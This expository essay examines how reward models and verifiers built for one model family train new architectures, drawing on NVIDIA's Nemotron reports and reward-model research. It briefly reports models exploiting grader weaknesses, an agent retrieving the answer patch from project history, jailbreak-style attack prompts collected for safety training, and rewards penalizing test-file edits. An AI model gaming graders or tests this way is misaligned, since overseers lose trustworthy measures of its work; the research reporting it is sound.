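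The new environments covered formal proofs, command-line work and two aspects of safety. For one of the safety environments, NVIDIA ran automated attacks on an early version of Super and kept the prompts that most often got past its safeguards, so the environment is partly fitted to that model. Another laboratory could reuse the prompts, but they might be too easy for a system with different weaknesses.

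NVIDIA also introduced PivotRL, a method for tasks that take many steps. Running a complete attempt for every update takes a lot of computing, so PivotRL starts from recorded attempts by expert models. It picks out the steps where Super's next action is uncertain and rewards Super for choosing an action similar to the expert's. This saves computing but ties the reward to how another model solved the task. A system that reached the right result by an unusual route would get full reward from a verifier that checks only the result, but could get less under PivotRL.

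NVIDIA built Super's chat grader from the same Qwen3 model as Nano's, but this time trained it to follow written principles. This let the engineers steer Super's behaviour on subjects such as safety and its own identity. They also used the grader more widely, to score answers throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning and again in a separate stage at the end.

Super solved 60.47% of the tasks on SWE-bench, compared with 41.9% for GPT-OSS-120B, a transformer of similar size, and 66.40% for Qwen3.5-122B, also a hybrid, with full attention in only every fourth layer. On a test of customer service for a telephone company, Super scored 64.36, far behind Qwen3.5's 95.00. On the Arena-Hard-V2 chat test it scored 73.88, close to Qwen3.5's 75.15 but well below GPT-OSS-120B's 90.26. But it produced text up to 7.5 times as fast as Qwen3.5 and 2.2 times as fast as GPT-OSS. The inherited tools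 helped to produce a fast and useful hybrid, but it did not match the best models of its size on every kind of work.

### Ultra: the grader becomes a hybrid

NVIDIA stopped using a Qwen-based chat grader for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model released in June 2026. It had found that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the grader, especially if the grader was smaller or less capable than they were. Graders that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA therefore built a new grader from the fine-tuned version of Ultra and trained it on more data.

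The change seems to have had more to do with size and ability than with architecture. The Qwen-based grader had over seven times as many parameters as Nano and about twice as many as Super, but it would have had less than half as many as Ultra. A transformer grader could train hybrids while it was clearly the larger model. This suggests that developers could start training a new architecture with an existing grader, but might need to replace the grader as their models improve.

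Ultra also provides the clearest measurements of what reinforcement learning did for a hybrid model. NVIDIA tested it after fine-tuning and again after training it on all the available environments together.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 34.5 | 44.5 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.5 | 65.8 |
| Telephone customer service (TauBench) | 55.7 | 82.7 |
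| Web research (BrowseComp) | 14.3 | 31.0 |
| Professional work (GDPval) | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 62.3 | 78.4 |
| Avoiding made-up answers (OmniScience) | 4.8 | 46.3 |
| Olympiad mathematics (IMOAnswerBench) | 85.1 | 84.5 |

The largest gains came in customer service, web research, instruction following and admitting ignorance. Mathematics scores, which were already strong in the fine-tuned model, fell slightly. These figures combine the effects of verifiers and AI graders, so they don't show how much either contributed. They also reflect a newer set of tasks, since NVIDIA had added recent collections to its training data and measured the difficulty again.

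A model can improve on familiar tests without becoming more useful. To check for this, NVIDIA set aside two tests, PinchBench and ProfBench, and ran them only once, after it had finished the model. On PinchBench, which tests coding agents, Ultra scored 90.0, and the best of the six rival open models scored 91.3. On ProfBench, which covers professional research, Ultra scored 56.0, level with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, and the best score was 59.9. The gains apparently carried over to tasks that NVIDIA had not tracked during development.

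The software-repair environment needed more protection because an agent could sometimes find the correct patch in the later history of the project it was supposed to repair. NVIDIA deleted that history from each copy and blocked the commands that could download it again. A capable system with any architecture could exploit such a leak, so a laboratory that reuses an environment should expect to fix some flaws in it.

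Running the environments at this scale also took a lot of engineering. Of the software failures NVIDIA recorded during Ultra's reinforcement learning, 56% came from the software that generates the model's text and 36% from the isolated machines and tool calls. Text-generation failures would be a particular worry for a new architecture, because its text-generation software has had less use.

### The October 2026 models

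*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes how NVIDIA initialized the new Super model from the old one and the smaller Lightning from Nano. Each then learned from the next-larger Nemotron model for a trillion tokens. Lightning's remaining training was a simple sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Super's was longer and included a chat grader and several specialized teachers.

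That chat grader was a new version of Ultra's, so a hybrid was now grading another hybrid. It had been trained to reason more briefly so that it could score answers faster. NVIDIA still used an outside model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to check the reasoning teacher's answers in mathematics and science, and used unit tests to check the teacher's code. For video, NVIDIA built verifiers that scored how accurately the model followed objects from frame to frame.

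NVIDIA's new Super scored 51.78 on SWE-bench Pro, slightly above Ultra's 49.66, although it uses 12 billion parameters per token and Ultra uses 55 billion. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored 60.67 to Ultra's 54.78. But other open models had also improved. Qwen3.8 Flash-Next scored 60.37 on SWE-bench Pro and 85.80 on Terminal-Bench, and GLM-5.3 Flash scored 59.70 and 82.70. Super was 1.9 times as fast as Qwen3.8 Flash-Next in a test of interactive use.

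Surge AI later trained the same model successfully with its own tasks and graders, so the approach doesn't depend on NVIDIA's staff or graders.

### How different are these hybrids from transformers?

The Nemotron models still contain a few attention layers, which may be disproportionately important. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes them as "anchors" that let information travel between any two points in the text. When NVIDIA compressed Nano by storing its numbers less precisely, the six attention layers were the part most sensitive to the change, and the engineers left them uncompressed. This suggests that Nano depends heavily on attention, though sensitivity to rounding isn't a direct measure of importance.

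The models had also been trained on a great deal of transformer-written text before any grader scored their answers. Nano's fine-tuning examples came largely from transformers, and its earlier training included about 2.1 trillion new tokens of web text that a smaller Qwen3 model had rephrased. The style of Nano's answers was therefore probably fairly familiar to the larger Qwen3 model that graded them.

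An experiment with Ultra suggests that this familiarity matters. The specialized teachers that scored its text token by token were all built on Ultra, but some had learned from different fine-tuning data. When NVIDIA started scoring immediately, Ultra's result on GDPval rose from 28.9 to only 35.3. When it first trained Ultra briefly on examples like the teacher's, the result reached 46.7, close to the teacher's 49.5. On BrowseComp, Ultra finished at 33.0 without this preparation and 44.4 with it. NVIDIA attributes the difference to the teachers giving unreliable scores to attempts unlike those they had learned from.

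The teacher and student had the same architecture here, so differences in training data alone caused the trouble. A very different architecture could therefore be easy to train with borrowed graders if it wrote in a way familiar to them. A system that had learned without human or transformer text might be much harder for them to judge, and the hybrids provide little evidence about that case. Verifiers that check only the result should be less affected.

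Architecture can still cause faults that a benchmark score doesn't reveal. Mamba layers update a running memory at every token, so small rounding errors can build up as the text gets longer. When NVIDIA stored the memory of an early version of Super less precisely, its accuracy on LiveCodeBench barely changed, from 72.91% to 73.24%, but its average answer grew by 37%, from 21,769 tokens to 29,812. Rounding up or down at random, with the odds set so that the errors cancel out on average, brought the length back to 21,392 tokens.

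NVIDIA mostly compares its hybrids with other companies' finished models. These comparisons show that transformer-based graders can train a hybrid to a useful level, but not whether the hybrid learned more slowly or less well than a transformer would have. Measuring that would require training a hybrid and a transformer on the same data, with the same graders and the same amount of computing.

Diffusion language models are a more demanding case because they also generate text differently. Besides the estimated probabilities and the trouble with hard coding tasks described earlier, another complication is that some diffusion models aren't trained from scratch. DiffusionGemma, for example, owes part of its ability to the conventional model it came from. A stronger test would take a diffusion model trained from scratch, give it the same environments and graders as a conventional model, and compare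 how much each improves.

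## Does a reward model built around one model train another equally well?

A reward model can train a policy with a different architecture, as the Qwen-based grader did when it helped train NVIDIA's first hybrid models. But other experiments found large drops in performance even when the reward model and the policy were both transformers with the same parameter count, tokenizer and pretraining. Architecture may matter less than how well the reward model fits the policy's answers.

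A typical reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of predicting the next token, so it can score any text it can read. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Training adjusts the scores r₁ and r₂ so that this formula predicts the marks:

P(first answer is better) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A 2-point lead in score means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring answer is better, and a 0.1-point lead means a 52.5% chance. Training fits these differences only for the kinds of answer in the training data. The reward model still scores other kinds, but it may rank them incorrectly or give them all nearly the same score.

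### Seventeen training runs

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how useful it will be. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

The first experiment used reward models to pick the best of several answers, which leaves the model that wrote the answers unchanged. An early version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven existing benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. Reward models with higher scores on the reward-model benchmark tended to select better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

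The researchers then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, always starting from the same version of Tulu. That version averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training. Another version, trained directly on preference pairs without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

Nine of the reward models came from the policy's lineage, were trained on similar prompts and had at least decent benchmark scores. Those scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies they trained all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Three other reward models, which started from Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, but the policies they trained reached only 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4.

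The six reward models below each went through their data once at the same learning rate, so they allow a fairly direct comparison.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | Benchmark score | Picking the best of 16 | Policy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
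| Tulu | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

Reinforcement learning raised the policy's average score by 5.4 to 6.3 points with the Tulu-based reward models and by 0.4 to 2.3 points with the Llama-based ones. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the gap remained.

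The Llama-based reward models were the best of the six at picking from 16 answers written by the starting policy, so they could judge its work well, at least on those benchmarks. Something else must have gone wrong. Their scores may have varied too little, or their judgements may have become less reliable as training changed the policy's answers, but the experiments don't show which.

Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. If such a small difference can remove most of the benefit, a policy with a new architecture and new training data might lose even more. But this evidence comes from only three reward models, which shared one starting point and were all used to train the same policy. The reward model's training data also mattered. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on the Skywork data, whose prompts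 differed from those used in reinforcement learning, brought the policy to 57.0 and 58.5.

All 17 reward models used the policy's tokenizer, because Malik and colleagues found it complicated to combine different tokenizers. Their results therefore don't cover a Qwen-based reward model training a Tulu policy, or any policy with a new tokenizer. They advise developers to reuse the recipe for a high-scoring reward model instead of its saved parameters. A laboratory with a new architecture could do this by training its own reward model with the same preference data, software and settings.

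Laboratories that prefer to download a reward model may find little variety. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the top 30 entries on the original RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. Yet when they trained reward models from 40 chat models, the best alternatives scored up to 14% higher than Llama models of similar size. They compared only benchmark scores, which Malik and colleagues' results show can be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training.

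### Accurate scores with too little spread

An accurate grader can be a slow teacher, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason. They distinguish between accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs that the grader puts in the right order, and reward variance. For a given prompt, reward variance is:

V = average of (r − m)²

Here r is the grader's score for an answer drawn from the policy, and m is the average of these scores. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the gaps between them.

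Their main theorem sets a minimum for the training time T that the policy needs to improve its average reward by a chosen amount:

T ≥ C × V^(−1/3)

V is now the starting policy's reward variance averaged over all training prompts. C depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the maximum answer length and how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to the true quality of the answers as well as the grader's scores.

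If all the likely answers have almost the same score, moving probability between them hardly changes the average score, so the gradient (the slope that training follows) is nearly zero. Razin and colleagues also prove that the slope can't steepen quickly, because the quantities that control how it changes are small too.

For example, suppose one grader scores two policies, each of which gives two equally likely answers to a prompt. Policy A's answers score 0.9 and 0.1, each 0.4 from the mean, so the variance is 0.16. Policy B's answers score 0.50 and 0.52, each 0.01 from the mean, so the variance is 0.0001. If the grader scores the better answer higher for both policies, its accuracy is 100% on each. But the variance is 1,600 times smaller for B, and the cube root of 1,600 is about 11.7, so the variance term in the bound is about 11.7 times larger for B.

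B won't necessarily take 11.7 times as long to train, because the theorem gives only a minimum time and C may differ between the policies. V is an average over prompts, so a few prompts with nearly tied scores do little harm if the grader's scores separate the answers to other prompts.

The same reasoning explains why one grader can suit one policy and not another. Suppose a question about sorting a list has two good answers, one using a loop and the other a library function. One grader gives a high score only to the loop, and another only to the library function. A policy that often writes loops and almost never uses the library will learn quickly from the first grader and very slowly from the second. A policy with the opposite habits will learn quickly from the second and very slowly from the first, even if both policies start out equally good. Razin and colleagues prove that such cases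 exist, but not that they are common.

The proofs simplify real training by assuming very small learning steps and an exactly known gradient, while developers estimate the gradient from a sample of answers. The time bound covers models that write one token at a time, including the Nemotron hybrids but not diffusion language models. The result about different policies applies to a simpler model that has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

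### How much does variance matter in practice?

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on small language models. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true quality of an answer, because human ratings were too expensive. They made a perfectly accurate grader with low variance by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 for half of the prompts. Policies trained with it improved much more slowly than policies trained with ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly.

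With the open model Pythia-2.8B, the correlation between a grader's reward variance and the policy's gain in true quality was 0.83 after one epoch of training. In three similar experiments with a smaller Pythia model, the correlations were only 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. Variance predicted gains in the grader's own score much better than gains in true quality, but the grader's score can rise without the answers getting better. The average of variance and accuracy usually predicted true quality better than either alone.

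The researchers also used four public reward models to train six policies, and the best reward model did depend on the policy. For a version of Llama 3.2 1B that the researchers had fine-tuned, a reward model from an earlier Tulu project produced the largest gain, 0.320 standard deviations of true quality. For Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same model, the Tulu reward model produced the smallest gain, 0.097, and a Llama-based reward model produced the largest, 0.124.

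Still, every reward model improved every policy, including Gemma-based reward models training Pythia policies, which use a different tokenizer. Each reward model's variance differed only about twofold between the policies. The cube root of two is 1.26, so the term in the bound changed by roughly a quarter, far less than in the example of policies A and B. The real differences may be larger, because Razin and colleagues first put the scores on a common scale using samples from each policy, which would remove any general narrowing of a grader's scores for one policy. Improvement in ArmoRM's scores is also weaker evidence than the benchmark results in *RewardBench 2*, because ArmoRM is itself a Llama-based reward model.

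### Rescaling the scores

If a grader gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, developers could scale up the differences. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, does this by dividing each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's scores. Policy A's advantages of +0.4 and −0.4 become +1 and −1, and so do policy B's advantages of +0.01 and −0.01, so the two policies receive equally strong training signals.

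Rescaling works well if the small differences are meaningful, but it also magnifies errors, and it can't separate scores that are exactly equal. Suppose incidental details of wording add a random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Policy A's answers score 0.8 apart, so the errors almost never change their order. Policy B's score only 0.02 apart, so the errors reverse their order about 39% of the time, and after rescaling, each reversal pushes the policy just as hard in the wrong direction.

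Razin and colleagues warn about this noise. In preliminary experiments, multiplying all the rewards by a constant didn't change their main findings. They also repeated some of their tests with GRPO, and the choice of reward model still mattered for some policies. For Pythia-1B, the best reward model produced a gain of 0.131 and the worst 0.067. For the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, all four produced gains between 0.274 and 0.290, too close to separate reliably. Rescaling may therefore help a new architecture when a grader's scores are compressed but still in the right order. It can't recover differences between answers that the scores don't reflect. Razin and colleagues suggest sampling more answers per prompt or training the reward model to score good and bad answers further apart.

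### Do graders prefer familiar output?

A grader may also favour answers that resemble its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with tasks that a program could check. They asked 12 models to judge whether answers met requirements such as passing a unit test. Looking only at failed requirements, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models.

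On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own answers as with other models' answers. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so the ratio is probably so high partly because it made very few mistakes about other models. The ratio was 1.7 to 1.8 for two Claude models, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B showed no clear preference for itself. On a set of instruction-following tasks, most judges slightly favoured their own answers, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

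Vaguer criteria allowed self-preference to have larger effects on total scores. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 overrated itself by more than 4 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B by nearly 11. Two Llama judges showed no self-preference. A majority vote among judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

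Reward models have a similar, smaller bias. Malik and colleagues had them rank answers from eight models to 977 prompts and found a slight but statistically significant preference for answers from their own base model or its relatives. The preference remained when the reward models were separated by training data. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites research in which judges favoured models that behaved like them, even when those models came from a different family.

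It's less clear what the graders are responding to. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of judges comparing answers in different languages, found only a weak correlation, about −0.3 to −0.4, between a judge's preference for a text and how unpredictable the text was to that judge. A stronger correlation would have suggested that an unusual style is a serious disadvantage. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to answer length and to a judge's ability to recognize its own work.

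*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also suggests that recognition matters. In one experiment, judges rated selections made by different models, with no stylistic clues about who had made them. Self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. In another experiment, labels attributing the material to the judge or to another model did change the ratings. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce self-preference by changing the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of training.

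A new architecture could therefore get lower scores than it deserves when AI judges compare it with established models. But training uses only the differences in score between one policy's own answers. If a grader takes 0.2 off every answer for its unfamiliar style, the group's mean score also falls by 0.2, so the advantages stay the same.

The deduction does harm when it varies between answers. Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer in its own style, which deserves 0.80 but gets 0.60, and a mediocre one in a style familiar to the grader, which gets 0.65. Training will push the policy towards the mediocre answer. Over many prompts, this might make a new system write more and more like the grader's family and lose useful habits. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make models exploit graders sooner, but they did not test this in training. Their 12 judges included no diffusion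 language models or continual learners, so their findings about model families may not extend to new architectures.

### Why did the Nemotron grader work?

NVIDIA's Qwen-based grader helped to train Nemotron 3 Nano despite coming from a different family. This may conflict less with the results from *RewardBench 2* than it seems to. NVIDIA did not train a second Nano with a grader from Nano's own lineage, so nobody knows how much better that version might have been. Nano's quality also reflects its training with verifiers. Even the Llama-based reward models raised Tulu's average slightly.

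One possible explanation is that the Nemotron grader wrote out its reasoning and compared answers in pairs. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that output a score directly, so their results may not apply to this kind of grader. Comparing pairs also helped spread out the scores, because NVIDIA's tie-breaking rule could turn two scores of 4 into 5.5 and 2.5, raising their variance from 0 to 2.25.

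Pairwise comparison remains a plausible explanation, despite some evidence against it. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was considerably worse in pairwise comparisons than when judges scored each answer separately. But their comparisons set a judge's own answer against another model's, while NVIDIA's compared two of Nano's answers, so any general bias against Nano's style would mostly cancel out. Testing the explanation would require training the same policy with both kinds of grader.

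Similar training text is another possible explanation. Nano was trained on so much transformer-written text that its answers probably resembled the text the grader was trained on. One of Razin and colleagues' experiments partly supports this idea. A Pythia-1B policy fine-tuned on general data produced a reward variance of 0.374 with a reward model trained on other models' answers. When they instead fine-tuned the policy on the preferred answers from the reward model's training data, the variance was 0.746, almost as high as the 0.755 produced with a reward model trained entirely on the policy's own answers.

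Familiar text can't be enough by itself, though. The Llama-based reward models shared Tulu's pretraining, and their preference data included answers from the version of Tulu they later trained, yet they trained it badly. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained on other models' answers ordered only 56.7% of the policy's answer pairs correctly, compared with 70.2% for the one trained on the policy's own answers. Similar text seems to have restored the spread of the scores but not their accuracy.

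Size could also explain the difference. The Nemotron grader was far larger than Nano, while the reward models in the 17 runs were about as large as the policy. NVIDIA replaced that grader as its own models grew, which fits this explanation. Nobody has varied size, lineage and type of grader separately, so a laboratory can't yet predict whether a particular grader will suit its new model. It would be safer to run a short trial with several graders and check the results with verifiers or people.

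### Retraining a grader on the new model's answers

If no existing grader works well, the laboratory can train one on its own model's answers. Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B. They built five reward models from the policy and varied how many training prompts came with pairs of the policy's own answers, while the rest came with answers from other models.

| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
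|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

Using the policy's answers for half of the prompts gave about three quarters of the possible improvement in both variance and accuracy on its answers, with almost no loss of accuracy on other models' answers. So a laboratory could keep much of an inherited preference dataset and replace the rest. All five reward models started from the policy, so the first row also shows that a shared origin doesn't guarantee a good fit.

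Retraining a reward model has a modest computing cost. Malik and colleagues needed 64 GPU hours to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model for one pass through its data, and 1,280 for a 70-billion-parameter one. At an assumed $3 per GPU hour, that is about $190 and $3,800. Each of their reinforcement learning runs used 16 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU hours, so retraining the smaller reward model would add about 8% to the GPU hours of one run.

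Labels could cost much more. The Tulu preference data contains about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o. People would need 9,000 hours to compare that many new pairs at two minutes each. Razin and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for their reward models, and comparing new answers to half of them would take about 550 hours at the same speed. An AI judge would be far cheaper, but the new grader might learn the judge's preference for familiar styles. Developers could check for this with human labels on a small sample, and could use verifiers wherever a program can tell which answer is right.

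The laboratory would also have to choose between retraining an existing transformer-based grader, which it could do straight away, and building a grader from its new model so that the two share a lineage. The second option requires the new model to be fairly capable already. In Ahrabian and colleagues' tests, a reward model built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9 on RewardBench, while one built from Tulu's fine-tuned version of it scored 84.2. The laboratory might therefore need to use an existing grader with early versions of its new model, until the model is good enough to be made into a grader.

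Retraining the grader once may not be enough. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's answers, so the grader's data gradually goes out of date. Malik and colleagues note that some earlier projects retrained their reward models as the policy improved. Each round of retraining would need fresh answers and labels as well as GPU hours.

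## Can graders teach a system that cannot yet do the task?

Even a perfectly accurate grader can't teach a system much about a task it always fails, because attempts that all get the same score contribute nothing to training. This limits any pass-or-fail verifier, and it matters most for a new architecture that starts out weak. Demonstrations, easier tasks and partial credit can get such a system started, but they take extra work, and some systems might not be able to use demonstrations.

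### How often does a group teach anything?

Suppose a policy passes a task with probability p and makes 16 independent attempts. All 16 fail with probability (1 − p)^16, and all 16 pass with probability p^16. In every other case the group contains both passes and failures, so the chance that it provides something to learn from is:

1 − (1 − p)^16 − p^16

NVIDIA used 128 prompts in each training step for Nemotron 3 Nano. The table shows how many of the 128 groups would be informative if every task had the same pass rate.

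| Pass rate | Chance that a group is informative | Informative groups per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.997% | 128 |
| 10% | 81% | 104 |
| 1% | 15% | 19 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.2, or one every five steps |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

At a pass rate of 0.01%, the policy makes about 10,000 attempts for each informative group, which usually contains one pass with an advantage of +0.94 and 15 failures with −0.06 each. Developers can sample more attempts per task, but a 50% chance of seeing at least one pass takes about 69 attempts at a pass rate of 1% and about 6,900 at 0.01%. Learning is slowest at the start, because informative groups become ten times as common once the pass rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%.

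An average pass rate can hide the problem. A system that always solves one task in 100 and never solves the others also averages 1%, but none of its groups are informative. Developers therefore need to measure the pass rate on each task.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training models on a few GPUs, describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model. But a model can learn even when the reward is usually zero. A 32-billion-parameter model training on competition mathematics got no reward on 70% of the steps, and Verma nearly stopped the run before realising that the model was learning steadily from the rest. Verma recommends recording how many groups fail completely and how many pass completely, and deciding, before a run starts, when to abandon it.

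A model can also score zero for reasons other than a lack of ability. In Verma's first attempt at Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of answers were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trained agents to analyse data, found that a model without preparatory training often broke the required format or stopped before submitting anything the final judge could score. The inherited formats and limits described earlier could cause the same problems for a new architecture.

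### What Nemotron learned before its first reward

Nemotron 3 Nano was already a capable model when reinforcement learning began. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports pretraining on 25 trillion tokens, including 4.3 million difficult science questions with reasoning and answers, all written by a large Qwen3 model. Fine-tuning then used over 18 million samples. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote the mathematics solutions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers to competitive coding problems, and Qwen3-Coder-480B supplied recorded attempts at software repair. After this training, NVIDIA selected and ordered the reinforcement learning tasks by the model's pass rate.

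Nano's results on formal proofs suggest how much a model can learn from demonstrations without any rewards. NVIDIA converted 580,000 theorems from online mathematics forums into 550,000 statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A specialized transformer, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, made up to four attempts at proving each statement, with eight rounds of correction. It produced 920,000 proofs that passed the checker, and NVIDIA kept 300,000 examples for fine-tuning.

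Nano proved 50.0% of the problems on the MiniF2F test at the first attempt, compared with 5.7% for the Qwen3 transformer of similar size and 12.1% for GPT-OSS-20B. None of Nano's reinforcement learning environments covered formal proofs, so its lead probably came mostly from the demonstrations. NVIDIA had selected these with the Lean checker, which only requires that the system producing the demonstrations can pass the check, even if the system being trained cannot. A laboratory could use inherited verifiers in the same way before its own system had solved any of the tasks.

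### A thousand environments and no general agent

OpenAI once tried to build a general agent from environments without this kind of preparation. *Universe* (2016) announced a collection of a thousand environments, including Flash games, browser tasks and Grand Theft Auto V. The agent saw the screen's pixels and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could use any program that a person could. OpenAI wanted a single agent that would use its experience in these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. When Universe came out, Jack Clark, who worked on the project, called environments and computation AI's new "strategic battleground" in his newsletter (Clark 2016, *Issue 19*).

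Early on, an agent learned to play a fast version of Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to +21, while people scored −11. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games. On some browser tasks, agents had trouble finding any behaviour that earned a reward, but they could learn those tasks by imitating recordings of people. OpenAI said from the start that solving all of Universe would take an agent far beyond the techniques of the time.

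In the essay *The Second Half* (2025), the AI researcher Shunyu Yao divides reinforcement learning into an algorithm, an environment and priors, meaning what the system knows before training starts. Yao argues that researchers focused on algorithms for decades, and that OpenAI then built environments such as Universe but still lacked the priors. Its agents never came close to general use of computers or the web, and skills learned in one area didn't transfer to another. Pretraining on language later supplied the missing knowledge.

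Andrej Karpathy, who worked on a web-browsing agent for Universe, gives a similar account in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). He says the project was far too early, because an agent that presses keys and clicks at random finds rewards too rarely to learn. For example, if booking a flight takes ten correct clicks in a row and an untrained agent has a 1 in 20 chance of making each one, it will succeed about once in 10 trillion attempts. Karpathy notes that developers now build computer-using agents on top of language models, which had to be developed first.

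Both men were explaining the failure years later. Computing power and algorithms had also improved by then, so the history can't show how much of the later success came from pretraining. OpenAI's browser tasks are more direct evidence, because imitation worked in the same environments where reinforcement learning struggled.

Language pretraining wasn't enough either. In 2019, Yao built CALM, an agent based on the early language model GPT-2, to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps to improve at one game, and what it learned didn't carry over to new games. Yao believes that agents began to generalize once they could reason in words before acting. If so, a new architecture will need prior knowledge and a way to apply it to unfamiliar tasks, neither of which an environment provides.

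### Learning from scratch by self-play

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is the best-known case against this view. It started from random play, given only the rules, and learned chess, shogi and Go without human games.

AlphaZero could do this partly because it played against itself. Two equally strong players each win about half of the games that aren't drawn, whether they are beginners or champions. AlphaZero's chance of winning therefore stayed in the range where results are most informative, and the difficulty rose automatically as it improved.

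Searching ahead also helped. *AlphaGo, Search, and Automated AI Research*, a blog post about AlphaZero's predecessor, points out that a game can last hundreds of moves and that perhaps only one of them decided the result. Rewarding every move in a won game therefore gives a mostly noisy training signal. If the program instead explores possible continuations from each position and trains its network to imitate the moves the search favours, the network gets a useful training signal at every move.

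Most practical work doesn't offer these conditions. A bug in a date function doesn't get easier to match a weak system, and a program can't search a customer's possible replies as reliably as it can search legal chess moves. AlphaZero shows that a system can learn from a win-or-loss signal alone when the environment supplies suitable opponents. To get the same effect, inherited coding and office environments would need tasks that range from easy to hard.

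### Partial credit

Developers can also give partial credit, as Mehta and Chen did for instruction following, so that the system can learn from differences in score between failed attempts. Whether this works depends on what developers give credit for.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several methods on a puzzle that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never solved. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each, and must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as expected, and so did two methods that score intermediate steps and one that encourages varied answers.

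The step-scoring methods failed because they measured progress by later success. They complete an attempt several times starting before a step and several times starting after it, then credit the step with any rise in the success rate. If every completion fails, both rates are zero and the step gets no credit. All the methods worked on a smaller puzzle with three branches of three points, which the model solved about 20% of the time at first.

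*RLVP* (2026) avoids this problem by rewarding actions that a program can check directly. In its software-repair example, an agent gets a bonus for running the tests or making measurable progress, and a penalty for destructive commands or editing the test files. Suppose four attempts all fail, but two ran the tests (+0.1 each), one earned neither a bonus nor a penalty (0) and one edited a test file (−0.1). Subtracting the mean of 0.025 gives advantages of +0.075, +0.075, −0.025 and −0.125. The agent can learn from these rewards to run the tests without editing them, but it can't learn how to fix the bug.

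Partial credit can also teach the wrong thing. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gave credit to programs that built successfully even if the proof of their correctness failed. This made training possible, but it encouraged the model to write templates that would build. *VeriGraph* found that credit for valid actions could hide weak reasoning between those actions. Its strongest signal came from combining rewards for the process, the inferences and the final answer.

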